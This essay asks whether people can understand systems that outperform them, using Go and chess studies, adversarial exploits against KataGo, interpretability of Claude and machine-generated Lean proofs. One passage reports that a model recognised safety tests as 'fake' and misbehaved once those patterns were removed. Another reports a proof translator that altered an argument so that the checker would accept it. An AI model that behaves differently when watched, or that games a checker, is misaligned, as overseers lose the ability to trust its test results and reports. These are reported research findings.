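People cannot yet talk with an extraterrestrial. But for about ten years they have had computer programs that play Go better than any human, and in 2026 programs began to prove famous conjectures that nobody had proved. Philosophers disagree about whether such programs have minds, but the programs do difficult intellectual work by unfamiliar means, so they are the best available test of whether people can understand something that outperforms them.

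The outcome has depended on what people were trying to do. Go players have learned from programs whose next move they could not predict, and mathematicians have used a program's results without being able to explain them.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it astonished the commentators by placing a stone further from the edge than professionals thought sensible. By the end of the match, people could predict that AlphaGo would probably win, but not how it would do so.

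In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how professionals played before and after this defeat. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first sixty moves of each game. For each position, KataGo, a later superhuman program, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gave 52 per cent, the human's move lost three percentage points and scored 97 out of 100.

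The average quality of play changed little between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers, and then rose sharply. Professionals also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played. These moves used to score about 0.6 points lower than other moves, but after the programs appeared the gap shrank to about 0.1.

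Other moves improved by about 0.6 points. That is small for a single move, but each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves. If the gains simply added up, a player who improved that much would gain about 18 points on an equally matched opponent who had not improved, and would win about two games in three.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved just by memorising what the programs did. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, so they removed those and found that the rest had improved too. By the 21st move, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence new to the records, so memory would have been little help, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. Players also improved at replying to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

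In the last test, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, and treated them as if they had been played just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a human's copy of one of these sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in new moves hardly changed.

So professionals seem to have learned something they could apply to positions they had never practised, which is good evidence of understanding. How much of it they could put into words is less clear. For generations, Go teachers warned against invading a certain point in the corner early in the game, because the opponent gets a strong wall of stones facing the centre. The programs invaded there anyway, and professionals took up the move. Teachers can now explain that the wall is often worth less than people thought. But a player could also get a feeling for this from thousands of positions without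 forming a theory.

The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since there was no comparable group of professionals who had never seen them. Still, it is hard to think of another cause for a jump just then, after 66 years of little change.

Players learned from the programs, but not all were happy about them. Lee retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was something he could not defeat.

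### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what was good about the programs' moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. They wanted concepts, by which they meant units of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, who can then use them to solve new problems. They looked for them like this:

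1. They found positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 68 per cent against the weaker one, so these positions probably involved things the program had learned late.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. The program represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for a simple pattern in those numbers that was consistently stronger in the chosen line, or consistently weaker if the plan was to prevent something. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
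3. They tested whether another player could learn it. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than they fitted human games, which removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

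Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion the following year. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally tried new ones on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

All four did better on the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, without saying whose they are. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

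| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn, planning to bring the bishop back to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which justified a move that looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, the king was weak enough to make it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what was wrong with the opponent's pawn. They had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand, and afterwards they solved two of four new ones.

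A grandmaster did not learn another concept, which was to gain space instead of winning back lost material, even if this left the king less safe. The grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in one of the last. Chess players learn early to get the king to safety, but AlphaZero was never taught to do this.

The experiment was very small, and its results could have other explanations. No grandmaster did both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis in between, so we don't know how much they would have improved anyway, or whether the second set was easier. Also, an answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. But the scores may be too low, because grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then chose a different one.

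The experiment suggests that the best human players could learn some AlphaZero concepts that were new to them. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because the researchers deliberately chose concepts that were easy to teach. Many of the 97.6 per cent of candidates that were rejected may have been ideas that people already had, or patterns that applied to only one position, so that figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond us.

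### Strange intelligence

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 out of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program that could beat every professional. He used a weakness that researchers had found with another program. He built a large loop around a group of KataGo's stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere, and it failed to react until the group was lost. Pelrine thought a human would easily have seen this coming. Nobody would have guessed at this weakness from KataGo's strength, since a person who played that well would surely have noticed the loop. KataGo was also the program Shin and colleagues used to judge professionals' moves. It was probably still a good judge of those, because professional games seldom contain such loops.

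Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect such combinations. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. Octopuses are stranger than dogs, and artificial systems are stranger still. A strange intelligence may have superhuman abilities and also make mistakes that hardly any person would make, even within the same subject.

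Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it a completely different label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this as one of their examples and cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken the mislabeling to show that the program never understood the image, but humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this proves that we lack intelligence.

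They conclude that we can infer little about a system's other abilities from one absurd mistake or one excellent test score. This makes strange systems hard to predict, because we often rely on such inferences with people. If a woman can explain tax law, we assume she can count her change, but with a strange system we have to check. People can learn a particular program's weaknesses by testing it, as Pelrine's colleagues did, but they may have to start again when its makers replace it.

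Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that we cannot rank minds on a single scale of intelligence, because there is no principled way to weigh, for example, chess against understanding speech. If they are right, this supports Hanson's objection that Vinge's comparison with animals treats intelligence as a ladder.

We can compare minds without an exact scale. Humans, for example, are better than dogs at nearly every kind of abstract reasoning. A machine could similarly be better than us at every kind of thinking that we need to understand it. We might still be better at other tasks, such as folding shirts, but that would not help us understand the machine.

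### Reading words that a model has not said

Researchers can also look inside artificial systems, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. A language model writes text one piece at a time. Before producing each piece, it passes a long list of numbers through many layers of calculation, each of which changes the numbers.

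Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate these numbers into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the numbers would affect the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to find what the numbers generally make the model likely to say, whatever it is writing. When they apply the lens to a new text, they get a short list of words.

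In one experiment, researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine" (3²) and then "seven" (the answer).

To check that such words affected what the model did, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". So they could explain this answer, at least in outline, and predict how it would change.

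The readable patterns never make up more than 10 per cent of the model's activity by the researchers' measure, but they strongly influence its answers. The researchers divided the model's representation of various concepts into a readable part and the rest, and used each to try to change its answers. Using the readable part put the new answer among the model's five most likely ones 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the rest. When the researchers suppressed the readable part altogether, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complicated reasoning.

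Looking inside a model can also show that a prediction based only on watching it pass a test was too optimistic. During some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had registered that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it had not before.

The lens is limited as a tool for finding alien concepts because it can only produce words in the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form only those that the model processes as a single piece. If the model represented an idea that no human word comes close to, the lens would show a few loosely related words or nothing readable. Its output is also mostly nonsense in roughly the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, so people outside Anthropic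 can at least check how the method works.

Progress in interpreting models may not keep up with changes in the models. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. The manuscripts cover subjects from number theory to statistical physics. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

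Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others.

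A mathematician can learn from Lean that a theorem is true without learning why. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

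That is a demanding standard, since mathematicians constantly rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. But when a person wrote the proof, they can usually find someone who understands it and can answer their questions, while there may be no such person for a machine's proof.

OpenAI's release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and the result simplified the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. He told the Financial Times that the proof was very hard to follow and that he did not know whether anyone understood it yet. *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, an article on the Russian news site mosregtoday.ru, relays the interview and adds that nobody had yet verified the proof. Kim could use the result because he needed only its statement, not its proof.

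Even when a formal proof comes with a written explanation, the two sometimes give different arguments. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. The solution included a paper for people to read and a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that their arguments differed. This can happen because a system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean's proof checker accepts the result, even if the system changed the argument.

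Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the certified proof works would have been studying a different argument, and the certification would not have revealed any mistake in the paper.

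### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 claim about a function closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He published no paper that a person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes what he released as roughly 17 million lines of Lean.

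Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, every day, reading that much would take about 68 years, so the problem of a proof too long to follow is no longer hypothetical.

Computers took a day to check it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about a proof like this shortly before the announcement:

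1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the original problem?
2. Does the code run without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it depend on a fault in Lean's kernel?

Independent groups checked these points using several versions of the kernel, written by different people, and found no mistake. None of the four questions is about why the hypothesis is true, and Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says that he directed the early work and that, by his own account, Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

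On the same day, another mathematician announced a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Specialists could follow this one, but within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. For the time being, mathematicians could trust only the other proof, which they could not follow.

Mathematicians had been discussing such a situation for some time. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews, recorded before the announcement, in which several of them said how they would feel about a verified proof that no human could understand. For Jordan Ellenberg, an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read would not count as a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, would consider it a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. He thought researchers could then divide it up and study one part at a time.

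Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, distinguished two reasons why people might fail to understand a proof. The explanation might be bad, or the proof might be so complicated that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. Only the second reason supports the claim that a patient teacher could not help. Someone could improve a bad explanation, and the physicist Adam Brown expects AI to become better than humans at both finding and explaining proofs.

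Nobody knows yet which reason applies to Alpöge's proof. Researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months searching it for insights. An older example suggests that such efforts may not be enough to make a proof clear. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to a large number of cases, which a computer checked. Mathematicians have since simplified the proof, but Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, says that they still have no conceptually clear one.

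Research on software might also help, as Letovsky (2026) hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, because a Lean proof is a kind of computer program. In the 1980s he studied how people understand programs, partly by analysing what programmers said aloud as they worked. Programmers seldom read a large program from beginning to end. They look for familiar patterns, guess what each part is for and read closely only where they have to. Somebody could explore the proof in the same way, and might find that a few ideas account for most of its length, or that thousands of different ones do.

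### Made by people

These systems are a much easier test than an alien would be. People designed all of them and could examine every number inside them. They could also show AlphaZero the same chess position as often as they liked, which Lem's scientists could not do with their ocean.

Most of the systems also learned from human material. Language models learn from human writing, so it is not very surprising that researchers find human words inside them. AlphaGo began by studying human games, but AlphaZero did not, so the grandmasters' success is better evidence that people can learn from a system that developed its own ideas. But people invented chess, and its rules fit on a page. A chess player also finds out within hours whether a plan has worked.

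Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, since it builds on structures that people had created. So its difficulty does not seem to come mainly from alien concepts. The code is in 175,187 files, which average fewer than a hundred lines each. A specialist could probably work through any one of them, but she would still have to find out how it fits into the proof.
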